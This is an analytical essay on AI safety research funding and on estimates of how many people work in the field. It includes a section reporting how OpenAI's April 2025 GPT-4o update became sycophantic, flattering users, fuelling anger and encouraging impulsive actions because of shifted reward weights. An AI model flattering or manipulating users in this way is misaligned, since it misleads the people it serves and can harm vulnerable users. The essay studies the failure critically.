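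The two programmes with published application numbers funded similar shares of their applications. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received over 300 applications for the systemic grants and funded fewer than 7% of them. It received over 800 for the Alignment Project and funded about 7.5%, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

The programmes differed more after shortlisting. AISI funded 20 of 82 shortlisted systemic proposals (24%), compared with 60 of 101 for the Alignment Project (59%). This could mean the systemic programme ran out of money while it still had good proposals, as the UK's interdisciplinary pilot did. But Alignment Project applicants worked with AISI staff to improve their proposals after shortlisting, which may have made more of them worth funding.

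The Alignment Project's awards span mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The announcement doesn't break down the £27 million by discipline, and the one for the systemic grants has no such breakdown either, so outsiders would have to estimate the split from project titles and could easily get it wrong. Two of the Alignment Project's grantees, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, are economists who will model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. This is social science relevant to sycophancy, but it may not involve observing users.

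Grant rules can also make studies with human participants harder to run. Neither the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* nor Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) mentions human participants. Both allow general research expenses, so payments to participants would probably qualify. But the Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, so a team running a study with several hundred participants would have to pay them before the grant money arrived.

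The UK AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025) originally said that grantees would normally be paid at the end of the project. Potential applicants objected, and within three months AISI switched to monthly payments in arrears, according to its *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. Schmidt limits indirect costs, such as buildings and administration, to 10% of a project. Universities often pay for ethics review from indirect-cost funding, so they may have to subsidise studies that need a lot of review.

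Funding for the field can also change quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) first said that the Alignment Project would open a second round in summer 2026. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to run other academic grants. A psychologist who has spent a year learning how chatbots work may have more to lose from such a change than a computer scientist, who can return to other machine learning problems while waiting.

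### Has safety funding become too technical?

Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger of the University of Edinburgh warned about a narrow approach in autumn 2023, before any of these programmes existed. Their Edinburgh Futures Institute essay, *A shrinking path to safety*, responds to the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce (the forerunner of AISI), which was recruiting technical experts and seeking technical organisations as partners.

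Vallor and Luger compare AI with cars. Engineers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and women died in crashes at much higher rates. More engineers with the same assumptions would not have noticed the mistake. Vallor and Luger say that making cars safe also requires knowing how drivers behave, how crashes injure different bodies and which trade-offs the public will accept. They argue that the same applies to AI, and that mixed teams of computer scientists, social scientists, philosophers and designers built many of its best safety tools.

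The car example supports Vallor and Luger's claim that technical skill isn't enough, but it doesn't show that public funding had narrowed. The essay gives no spending figures, and it criticises a plan for hiring people into government, which is only one part of public support for research. It also lists several large publicly funded research programmes that already combined disciplines, including BRAID, which Vallor and Luger direct. If those programmes grew while the taskforce hired engineers, public funding could have broadened overall.

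The best reply to their argument is that AISI then opened the systemic grants to every field, set up a team that uses social science methods, and made emotional dependence a funding priority. A government body can also reasonably hire people with skills it lacks. In 2023, ministries already employed economists and lawyers, but few people who could test an advanced AI model.

The reply doesn't fully answer the concern, because including more disciplines is different from funding research on people. AISI calls alignment a multidisciplinary effort, but its largest programme mostly funds other disciplines to help solve a problem that AI researchers have defined. Vallor and Luger want those disciplines to help decide what counts as harm, so an Alignment Project grant to an economist might meet AISI's idea of breadth but not theirs.

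The systemic grants come closer to what Vallor and Luger asked for, but engineering and business bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, led the assessment. It is unknown whether this affected social science proposals, because AISI hasn't published the rejected ones.

### How OpenAI released a sycophantic update

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, shows that things can go wrong even when a company is aware of a problem. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April it had seen that the model was behaving badly, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

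OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that an update to its model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when the company tested them separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

OpenAI trains its models on several such signals and gives each a weight. It believes that the combined changes weakened its main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the totals are

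honest: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

flattering: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63

and training favours honesty. If its weight falls to 60%, the honest answer gets 0.60 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery. Nobody has to decide to reward flattery for this to happen.

OpenAI published this early assessment within a week of the release and didn't report an experiment that separated the effects of the changes. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

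Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of subjects such as maths, coding and personality generally looked good. In an A/B test, the company also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old model. These users seemed to like the new model, as one would expect if people enjoy flattery.

Expert testers at OpenAI also talked to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favourable test results over these impressions, and later said this was "the wrong call". The programmer Willison (2025) thought this was the company's biggest mistake.

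The case seems to reflect a gap between research and release testing more than ignorance of the risk. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and discouraged it in its published rules for model behaviour, but had no release test for it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release were mostly about malicious users, whereas here the user was the one at risk.

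The people training the model could see that each change worked, the product measures showed that users were happy, and the safety tests covered other problems. The testers came closest to noticing the problem but could report only a feeling. OpenAI describes its checks but not how its teams are organised, so this division of responsibilities is partly a guess.

A psychologist with the authority to delay the release might have asked what the testers meant by "off" and designed a quick experiment to find out. But hiring a psychologist wouldn't have been enough if the company still trusted its A/B test more. OpenAI had people with relevant knowledge but no way for that knowledge to affect the decision.

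### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would consider blocking a release over personality and other behaviour problems, even when the evidence was hard to quantify and the A/B results looked good. It planned to give more weight to expert testers and let some users volunteer to try models early. These are sensible responses to the failures it described, but its posts don't show how well the new process works.

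Some of the other remedies could bring the problem back. In its earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people eventually tire of flattery. But participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more likely to say they would return to a sycophantic chatbot, so people might stay satisfied with it for a long time.

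OpenAI also planned to offer a choice of personalities. A user who wants blunt answers would benefit, while one who is losing touch with reality might choose the personality that agrees with him. Measuring how often each happens would require following users for months.

### Why this research is hard to do from outside

University researchers can pay people to talk to a chatbot, but they can't see what hundreds of millions of other users ask it. In Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), three former US consumer protection officials list open questions about AI companies, including whether the companies have run A/B tests to see how sycophancy affects growth, time spent or paid subscriptions, and what the results were. They also ask how many complaints the companies have received, and whether the executives responsible for sycophancy are paid according to user growth.

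A larger grant wouldn't let outsiders answer these questions. Schmidt Sciences offers its grantees computing power and credits for leading companies' models, which are useful for testing how a model behaves. But the credits don't provide conversation records, and a model accessed through a programming interface may lack the consumer product's memory and personality settings. Outsiders also can't change the product, so even when their results are convincing, the company has to act on them. It may hesitate if flattery brings people back, although a chatbot with a reputation for dishonesty might also lose customers.

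AI products can also change faster than grants are awarded. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, roughly one every ten weeks. The Alignment Project's first timetable allowed up to 16 weeks from opening the call to notifying applicants, before anyone could hire staff, get ethical approval or recruit participants. A model that was new when a team started its application would probably have changed before the team had any money. The sycophantic update was in use for only a few days, far too short for an outside study of its effects on people.

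Some results about a model remain useful after it is replaced. How often GPT-4o flattered people in April 2025 is weak evidence about a later model, but people's reactions to flattery probably change much more slowly than models do. Researchers can therefore make their results last longer by controlling the amount of sycophancy themselves instead of testing whatever a company has just released.

LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that takes this approach. Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo distinguish *numerical* sycophancy, where a model moves a factual answer towards the user's belief, from *verbal* sycophancy, where it only adds praise or reassurance. They plan to measure both in leading models, show people versions with different amounts of each, and then test whether the people make better or worse decisions. They will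 also vary how people interact with the model, since someone with little confidence may respond differently from an expert.

Raux's group suspects that some verbal sycophancy is useful, for example when a nervous new employee needs encouragement to accept good advice. If they are right, minimising sycophancy could make a product worse for some users. The same results could also help companies personalise flattery. Raux says that developers have not been very open about how they adjust sycophancy and whether the adjustments help, so his group may be repeating experiments that a company has already done.

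### Research inside the companies

The main argument against treating a shortage of grants as a shortage of work is that companies may be doing the work themselves. Each A/B test of a chatbot is an experiment on its users, and it may include far more people than any academic study. The company can also use the result immediately. If a company employs twenty psychologists to study its users, a small public budget for the same subject might only mean that the work is happening inside the company.

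Companies publish some of this research. In 2026, Anthropic published a study of people who ask its chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance. OpenAI has published a report on emotional use of ChatGPT and worked with the MIT Media Lab on a randomised trial of how chatbots affect people's wellbeing. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, links to both. University researchers struggle to study real conversations or run long trials without help from a chatbot's maker.

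The GPT-4o case partly supports this argument, because OpenAI was studying emotional reliance and a count of public grants would have missed that work. But the research didn't prevent the release, because it played no part in the decision. A problem can have researchers but nobody who can change the product based on their findings. More outside grants wouldn't fix that unless they also gave outsiders some influence over releases.

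In-house research also can't replace independent research on whether a company is causing harm. A company chooses which studies to publish, so readers can't tell whether it found nothing worrying or withheld a worrying result. This is why the Georgetown list includes a request for internal findings as well as published ones. It also includes a question about which independent groups can test a system for sycophancy before release.

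Company money in public programmes doesn't completely solve this problem. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners. The application guidance allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. There is no evidence that any company has used this rule to block criticism of its products, but a researcher who wanted to study whether ChatGPT harms its users might prefer a funder that gives OpenAI no say in which projects are funded.

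## Counting full-time staff organisation by organisation

Grant records leave out people who study AI products on a company's payroll, so measuring the effort that goes into a problem also means counting people. The usual method is a roster: list the organisations that work on the problem, estimate the FTE at each, and add them up. If organisation *i* has *n*ᵢ staff who spend an average share *s*ᵢ of their time on the problem, then

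total FTE = Σ *n*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

Outsiders can often find *n* on a website, but employers rarely publish *s*, so the counter has to guess it. The guess matters most for problems like sycophancy, which may be a small part of many people's jobs but almost nobody's whole job. The sum also leaves out every organisation the counter didn't think to list.

### McAleese's rosters of 2022 and 2025

Most recent figures for the size of the field trace back to Stephen McAleese, who has published two rosters. In 2022 he estimated that AI safety had about 400 full-time-equivalent staff, with 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and governance. Other estimates for that year ranged from about 100 to 300, though several covered only technical research.

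His 2025 roster has about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTE, or 1,100 in total. The published versions differ slightly. One lists 70 technical organisations, with 620 FTE at those still active, and 45 non-technical organisations, with 489 FTE. Another has 604 technical and 500 non-technical FTE.

McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and the work it had produced, then made what he called an intuitive guess at the number of full-time staff. For the large AI companies, he relied partly on published research agendas and papers, and counted teams that seemed to work full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He estimated 40 full-time equivalents (FTE) at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

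More than half of the technical entries have five FTE or fewer, while the ten largest make up nearly half of the total. Missing a three-person laboratory therefore changes the total by half a percent, but a wrong guess about one large company can cause a bigger error than missing a dozen such laboratories. Outsiders also have the least information about the large companies.

The roster has no category for harms that depend on how people use AI. It labels two groups of five FTE each "interdisciplinary", but the label describes how they work and doesn't show that they study users. Anyone working on sycophancy would be counted under a broad category such as "LLM safety", or not counted at all.

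The 2022 and 2025 rosters don't cover the same kinds of people, so comparing them doesn't show that the field nearly tripled in three years. The 2022 count included about 80 people in a row called "other", which covered independent researchers, academics outside the listed groups and people in training programmes. The 2025 technical list has no such row and names only two individuals.

The estimates for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, show how a change in judgement about what counts as AI safety work can look like growth. In 2022 readers objected that only a few of the centre's people worked on AI safety, and its estimate came down to 4. In 2025 McAleese entered 25. A member of the centre then replied that this figure covered a broad range of work in governance, ethics and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of it concerned the risks of highly advanced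 AI. That would be about 6 FTE, so the centre's safety work may have grown by half while its entry grew sixfold.

The count of 6 is better than 25 for measuring how many people try to prevent an AI takeover, but it excludes ethicists and humanities scholars, some of whom could be the relevant people to count for help with sycophancy.

### What readers found wrong

McAleese published his lists, and a reader noticed that Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, appeared twice, with 10 FTE in one row and 40 in the other. The reader wondered whether one row was for core staff and the other for volunteers, but McAleese said it was a mistake. Removing either row leaves a technical total that still rounds to 600, but the duplicate shows that two guesses about the same organisation can differ by a factor of four.

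A more serious fault is that McAleese charted the field's growth by assuming that each organisation had always had its present number of staff. DeepMind, founded in 2010, is therefore counted as having 30 safety researchers in every year from 2010 onwards. His total for 2015 is 56 technical FTE, more than half of them at DeepMind. A reader who was in the field at the time remembered at most 30 people, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

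Inflated early figures make growth look slower than it was. Growing from 56 to 620 in ten years requires 27% a year, while growing from 30 requires 35%. McAleese's curve, fitted to the years since 2010, gives 21%. Any forecast that extends this curve will have the same error.

Readers also questioned the low numbers for companies. McAleese acknowledged that many staff might work on safety some of the time, and that his method would miss them. If 1,000 engineers at a company each spent 5% of their time on safety, or one afternoon a fortnight, they would add 50 FTE, more than McAleese's figure for all of Anthropic's technical safety staff.

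One reader tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's revisions. His 2022 model put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, while his 2025 model put it above 100. The reader suggested that each new roster adds people who had already been working for years, and that if this pattern continues, the true technical total for 2025 would be 50 to 100% higher than McAleese's figure, or between 900 and 1,200.

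The revision for 2016 is poor evidence for this, because McAleese changed his model as well as his list. In his older model, each organisation grew steadily from almost nothing to its present size. With the 2025 list, that model gives roughly 35 FTE for 2016, while the new model gives 108. The change of model can therefore explain the whole increase without any newly discovered people.

There are better reasons to suspect an undercount of technical staff. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18 FTE, where the roster had 10. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, where the roster had 30. Others pointed to missing Chinese institutes and to dozens of other organisations that do some safety work. These corrections mostly come from people who noticed that a group they knew was undercounted or missing,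 and people have less reason to write in about an overcount. Still, the specific corrections are large enough to make a technical total well above 600 plausible.

The broadest objection was that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety. Some researchers work full-time on safety without calling it that or belonging to a listed group. McAleese accepted the objection. It matters particularly for interdisciplinary problems, because a psychologist who studies flattery has no professional reason to join an AI safety organisation.

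### Three estimates combined into one

Benjamin Hilton tried to rely less on any single list. In January 2023, the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours published his estimate of how many people were working directly on existential risks from AI, meaning risks of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. He made three estimates, each with a range he thought had a 90% chance of containing the true number.

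| Starting point | Technical FTE | Governance and strategy FTE |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of people and organisations | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| A model by Gavin Leech that includes academics | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's 2022 roster | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

Hilton combined them with a geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product:

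technical: (196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312

governance and strategy: (151 × 100 × 81)^(1/3) ≈ 107

The sum is 419, which he reported as around 400, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. Ordinary averages would have given roughly 460. The geometric mean gives less weight to a single high estimate, which makes sense when guesses are more likely to be off by a factor of two than by a fixed number of people.

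Averaging reduces error only to the extent that the estimates make different mistakes. If the errors were independent, the three technical ranges would combine into one of about 170 to 580. But all three estimates start from organisations already known in the field, so an unknown group would probably be missing from all three. A reader of McAleese's 2022 roster also reported that AI Watch lacked several well-known groups, including the Alignment Research Center and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Hilton was right to publish a wide interval, but its upper end may still have been too low.

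His inclusion rules explain part of the low figure. He counted researchers, engineers and other staff who seemed to work directly on technical safety, strategy or governance, and only the time they spent on existential risks. He left out

- people who were still learning the skills for such a job;
- engineers who built AI systems that safety researchers might use but that had another main purpose;
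- wider work on AI safety and ethics that might reduce existential risk indirectly;
- work on other problems that might affect AI risk, such as preventing war between great powers or improving how institutions make decisions.

These rules suit his question, but they would exclude most research on what flattery does to chatbot users, because its connection to extinction is indirect at best. His figure is therefore not an upper limit on the number of people working on sycophancy. Dividing the 400 among all known safety problems would also be a mistake, since many people who work on those problems were not counted in the 400.

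Hilton spent about two days on the estimate of 400. An earlier version, which took a few hours, had given 300, and he stressed that the increase reflected a better estimate, not a notable change in the number of researchers. He thought more work was unlikely to change anyone's decision, because the field is very small at either size. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to enter the field, but a funder choosing between two problems within it would need a more precise estimate than an interval whose upper bound is five times its lower bound.

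### Support staff

Hilton separately estimated the number of people in complementary roles, such as the managers and administrators who keep a research organisation running. He calculated the ratio of researchers to total staff at each organisation for which AI Watch had enough data, then applied the average ratio to the whole field. This gave an estimate of 770 FTE, with a 90% interval from 2 to 2,357.

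The lower limit is implausible, because it would mean that two people did all the support work for 400 others. It suggests that the ratios varied so much between organisations that they barely constrained the estimate. Still, whether to include support staff matters more than most of the errors that readers found in McAleese's lists, since adding Hilton's central figure would raise McAleese's total from about 400 to nearly 1,200.

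In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train people for the field, published *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*. It puts the number of people in non-research roles at a few hundred, compared with a few thousand researchers. That implies roughly one non-researcher for every ten researchers, whereas Hilton's figures imply nearly two support workers for every person doing direct work. Neither ratio is based on a direct count, and the two probably cover different jobs. Kairos and Constellation were writing about programme managers, organisation leaders and others who need to know the field well, while a ratio based on total staff also includes accountants.

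The definition also matters when comparing AI safety with other causes. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* compares the "a few thousand people" working on the most important AI risks with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 of the World Health Organization. The last two numbers include all employees. A fair comparison would include support staff at AI safety organisations or exclude them at the other two. This wouldn't reverse the conclusion, since many other organisations also work on the environment and health, but it could change the apparent ratio by a factor of two or more.

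Support staff can be as necessary as scientists in research on users. A trial with 800 participants needs someone to recruit them, pay them and handle complaints, and a count of researchers would leave that person out.

### Trainees

According to *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, about 20 research fellowships were expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and about seven other programmes, for work such as journalism and policy, were expected to train around 300. The research figure is a projection from public and private information, partly extrapolated from data that end in late 2024. If each research fellow counted as one person, the fellows would outnumber all the staff in McAleese's 2025 roster by about two to one.

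Counting them this way would overstate how much work they do. A full-time fellowship of three months is a quarter of a year's work, so 2,000 to 2,500 such fellowships would come to 500 to 625 FTE. At ten hours a week over the same three months, the total would be about 125 to 155 FTE. The real figure is probably between these estimates, because the programmes vary in length and intensity.

The number of fellowships may also exceed the number of fellows. Kairos and Constellation describe a typical route into research that passes through several programmes, including SPAR and MATS, which are both on their list. Someone who completed both in 2026 would be counted twice.

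Hilton's rule would exclude fellows because they are still training. That was sensible for his purpose, but some fellows do original research during their fellowship, and a count of current effort should include that time. The best solution is to report trainees on a separate line, in FTE, and add them to the main total only once they have jobs.

It is uncertain how many fellows get jobs in AI safety. MATS, one of the most selective programmes, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 fellows went on to work in the field. If every research fellowship did as well, the 2026 cohort would supply 1,600 to 2,000 workers. McAleese's growth rates, 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff, imply fewer than 300 additional FTE a year. Many fellows must therefore repeat a programme, replace people who leave, return to other work or take jobs at organisations missing from the rosters.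 If the last group is large, that would be further evidence of an undercount.

### "Over a thousand" or "a few thousand"

80,000 Hours now gives two figures for the field. Its career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports, citing McAleese, that over a thousand people were working full-time to reduce risks from advanced AI by 2025. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates a few thousand. It says McAleese's figure of 1,100 may be an undercount because he included only organisations that explicitly present themselves as working on AI safety.

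That description isn't quite accurate, because the list includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Leverhulme Centre, which both cover much more than AI safety. The underlying point is still sound, since the list would usually miss a researcher in an ordinary university department or product team. But 80,000 Hours doesn't show how it gets from 1,100 to a few thousand, so readers can't tell who makes up the difference.

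The counts also differ in scope. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* repeats the estimate that a few thousand people work on all major AI risks, but adds that not all of them focus on the danger of AI systems seeking power, so a count for that danger alone would be smaller.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave a similar answer when a reader of his newsletter asked for a breakdown by type of risk. 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record), but they were unpublished. From his knowledge of the organisations, Todd was fairly confident that the number of people working on misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended, was "thousands rather than tens of thousands". This is an informed opinion that outsiders can't check.

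Another figure supports the higher range. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, nearly 1,000 people who took courses from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, now have full-time roles in AI safety. If McAleese's total of 1,100 were right and both figures used the same definition of an AI safety role, about nine in ten people in the field would be BlueDot alumni. This is hard to believe, because many researchers entered the field before BlueDot began in 2021. Either McAleese's total is too low, BlueDot's figure uses a looser definition, or both.

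The same pages also overstate what the counts show about growth. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* compares 1,100 in 2025 with about 300 in 2022, although Hilton had already revised the 2022 figure to 400. *AI safety fieldbuilding* calculates growth of 3,000% since 2017 by comparing McAleese's count for 2025 with Todd's "few dozen" for 2017. McAleese's own list gives about 110 technical FTE when projected back to 2017. Todd's figure may well be closer to the truth for 2017, because the projection inflates early numbers. But a growth rate calculated from counts made with different methods partly measures the difference between the methods.

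### A newer count of company staff

The most recent count covers only four companies. For the March 2026 column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) asked leading AI companies how many of their staff worked on safety. They declined to give numbers, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Mint's version of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, describes the method.

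Glass.ai identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. At Anthropic it found 119, three times McAleese's figure for technical staff there.

Much of the difference could come from the definition. Glass.ai included people who keep systems secure and people who try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis, so it covered some harms to users that McAleese's categories don't mention. It also deliberately included staff with general job titles, fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws in a system). Bounty participants may not be employees and may spend only a few hours on the work. The 373 is therefore closer to a headcount than to an FTE total, even though Glass.ai described these people as full-time.

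OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none supplied its own figures. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose daily job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. Anthropic may be right, but a company that wanted to seem more careful than it is would say the same. The companies could help settle the question by publishing the number of people in each team and the share of their time spent on safety.

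McAleese's two lists include 105 FTE at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined, and none at xAI. Replacing the 105 with the new count of 373 raises his total from about 1,110 to about 1,380, which is still well short of a few thousand. If the field is that large, most of the remaining people would have to work in places that neither count searched thoroughly, and universities are the most obvious candidate.

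## Estimating the contribution of academics in adjacent fields

A roster of AI safety researchers would usually miss a computer science professor who makes image recognition more reliable and has never called that AI safety. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech tries to include such people. Leech starts with everyone in a large academic field, estimates how much of their work bears on safety, and discounts that work because the researchers were aiming at something else.

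Leech, then a PhD student, was responding to low estimates of the number of people in the field, such as a 2017 estimate by 80,000 Hours that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on how to make AI safe. He used "safety" to mean anything that helps to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system with abilities at least as broad as a person's. Research on flattery by today's chatbots would count only if it helped to control AGI.

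### From a whole field to a relevant share

The model separates dedicated safety researchers from everyone else. The dedicated group includes independent researchers, specialist institutes and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Perhaps a third of its work took place at universities, and Leech excluded this from the academic total to avoid counting it twice. For the other academics, he began with a rough estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 computer scientists working on AI.

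He then needed four fractions:

- *C* is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, or what AI systems are able to do.
- *S* is the share that goes into short-term safety, or making existing systems safe.
- *CS* is the share of capabilities work that also serves short-term safety. It is a single quantity, not *C* times *S*.
- *SL* is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem of controlling AGI.

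The safety-relevant share of all academic AI work is then

SR = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*)

The part before the plus sign covers people who set out to make systems more capable and improved safety in the process. For example, someone who stops a system from failing when its input is noisy has made it both more useful and safer. The part after the plus sign covers people who set out to make existing systems safe. Both parts include *SL* because, for Leech's purpose, safety work on existing systems matters only if some of it carries over to AGI.

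Multiplying SR by the size of the field gives the number of relevant academics. Leech then applied a relevance discount of 80%, so five hours of adjacent work count as one hour of work aimed at AGI. He chose a high discount to show that the academic contribution would be large even on pessimistic assumptions.

His numbers predate ChatGPT and are now out of date. Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers suggests that safety's share of AI research has since grown more than tenfold. His method is still useful, though. Hilton adapted it in 2023 for one of his three estimates, and counting academics outside the known safety organisations still requires some filter of this kind.

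### An illustrative calculation

The following values are made up to show how the formula behaves, and they are not Leech's. Suppose there are 90,000 academics, with *C* = 0.8, *S* = 0.02, *CS* = 0.05 and *SL* = 0.1. Then

SR = (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.02 × 0.1) = 0.004 + 0.002 = 0.006

The relevant share is 0.6%, or 540 people, which the discount reduces to 108. Leech cites a review of safety research from 2019 that covered about 110 AI researchers, most of them in or near the dedicated community. With these values, academics in adjacent work would roughly double the total effort, and two-thirds of their contribution would come from people working on capabilities.

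The table shows what happens when the values change.

| Change | Relevant academics | After the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|
| None | 540 | 108 |
| Field of 84,000 | 504 | 101 |
| Field of 103,000 | 618 | 124 |
| *CS* doubled | 900 | 180 |
| *SL* doubled | 1,080 | 216 |
| *S*, *CS* and *SL* all halved | 135 | 27 |
| *S*, *CS* and *SL* all doubled | 2,160 | 432 |

The size of the field is the easiest quantity to check, but going from the bottom of Leech's range to the top raises the result by less than a quarter. The result depends far more on fractions that nobody has measured. One careful reader of AI papers might guess that 5% of capabilities work helps with safety, another might guess 10%, and neither could show that the other was wrong. If three such guesses are all too high or too low by a factor of two, the result can be anywhere from 27 to 432.

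Some publication data could replace a guess, though not very well. For example, the 27% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers that met Silva and Oduro's narrower definition could stand in for *SL*. That would raise the example estimate to 1,458 academics, or 292 after the discount. But these labels record what a paper is about, not whether it would help anyone control an advanced system.

Research on transparency, which tries to reveal what a model has learned and how it reaches its answers, shows why it is hard to judge a field's contribution by its subject. Leech noted that transparency was central to 6 of the 11 proposals for aligning AGI in a recent summary. But a commenter on his post, who was installing AI models in hospital radiology clinics, believed that over 90% of research on explaining models had very little value for understanding how they work. He thought most of it aimed to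 make users trust the system. If he is right, hardly any of the work in a subfield may be relevant to safety even when its subject seems to be.

Leech counted academics as whole people, but most academics also teach. If those in the example spent two days a week on research, the 108 would become about 43 full-time equivalents (FTE). Adding 108 to McAleese's FTE totals would therefore overstate the academic contribution, even if every fraction were correct.

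Leech was highly confident that academics made a notable contribution but had low confidence in his particular estimates, and he warned that the model's averages were "not to be trusted". In a later comment, he said he thought the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound. The Centre for Effective Altruism gave the post a small prize (CEA, 2020), and its reviewer praised the reasoning and the models but remained undecided about the conclusions.

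Leech also called the model conservative because it left out industry and every academic field except computer science. These omissions make the total too low only if the fractions are about right. He acknowledged that short-term and long-term safety might be separate classes of problem, with work on one having a negligible effect on the other. *SL* would then be close to zero, and so would the whole academic contribution, however many people the model had left out.

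### Does the work need focused attention?

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, made the main objection in the comments on Leech's post. He put the chance that Leech was about right on the relative contributions of the two groups at roughly 30%, but thought it more likely that the discount should be larger. He believed that alignment probably needs people who focus on it, and that research by people with other goals will probably not help much with some of the core problems.

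Shlegeris suggested working backwards from results. He guessed that dedicated researchers did something like 70% of the work when each piece is weighted by its value, and said that this implied a discount much bigger than 80%. Whether it does depends on the sizes of the two groups. If the dedicated group has *D* people and the adjacent group has *A*, his guess gives

discount = 1 − (3/7) × (*D* / *A*)

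With 110 dedicated researchers and the 540 academics from the example, the discount is 91%. With 300 dedicated researchers, it is 76%, slightly lower than Leech's. So someone could accept Shlegeris's guess about value and still use a discount of about 80% if the dedicated group were large enough.

Shlegeris also argued that Leech's own examples hardly suggest that academia produces as much as the dedicated safety community. Leech listed nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, such as methods for inferring a person's goals from behaviour. He also named two pieces of dedicated safety work from the previous year that he thought were more significant than any of the nine.

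Leech replied that the nine were just examples he had come across, and that if he could think of nine with his shallow knowledge of AI, there were probably many more. He agreed that weighting by value would be better than counting heads, but said he had used headcount because it was easier. He asked whether anyone knew of a review of contributions to alignment that could supply the weights. He also identified a deeper disagreement about how much general skill in AI research transfers to alignment, and said he had assumed that a fair amount does.

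The list is weak evidence for either of them. Leech and Shlegeris both knew the dedicated research well, so they would have found its best papers more easily than useful papers scattered across the rest of computer science. A fairer test would be to ask people who solved a specific safety problem which earlier work they relied on, then check how much of it came from people with other aims.

Vojta Kovařík, another commenter, asked how much less useful research becomes when the researcher doesn't know about the danger it might help to prevent. He thought the loss might be only 10%, but wouldn't have been too surprised by 98%. In the example, a 10% discount would reduce the count of 540 academics to 486, and a 98% discount would reduce it to 11. He concluded that even a large loss wouldn't be a reason to ignore academia, because persuading academics to work on the problem for its own sake would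 then be very valuable.

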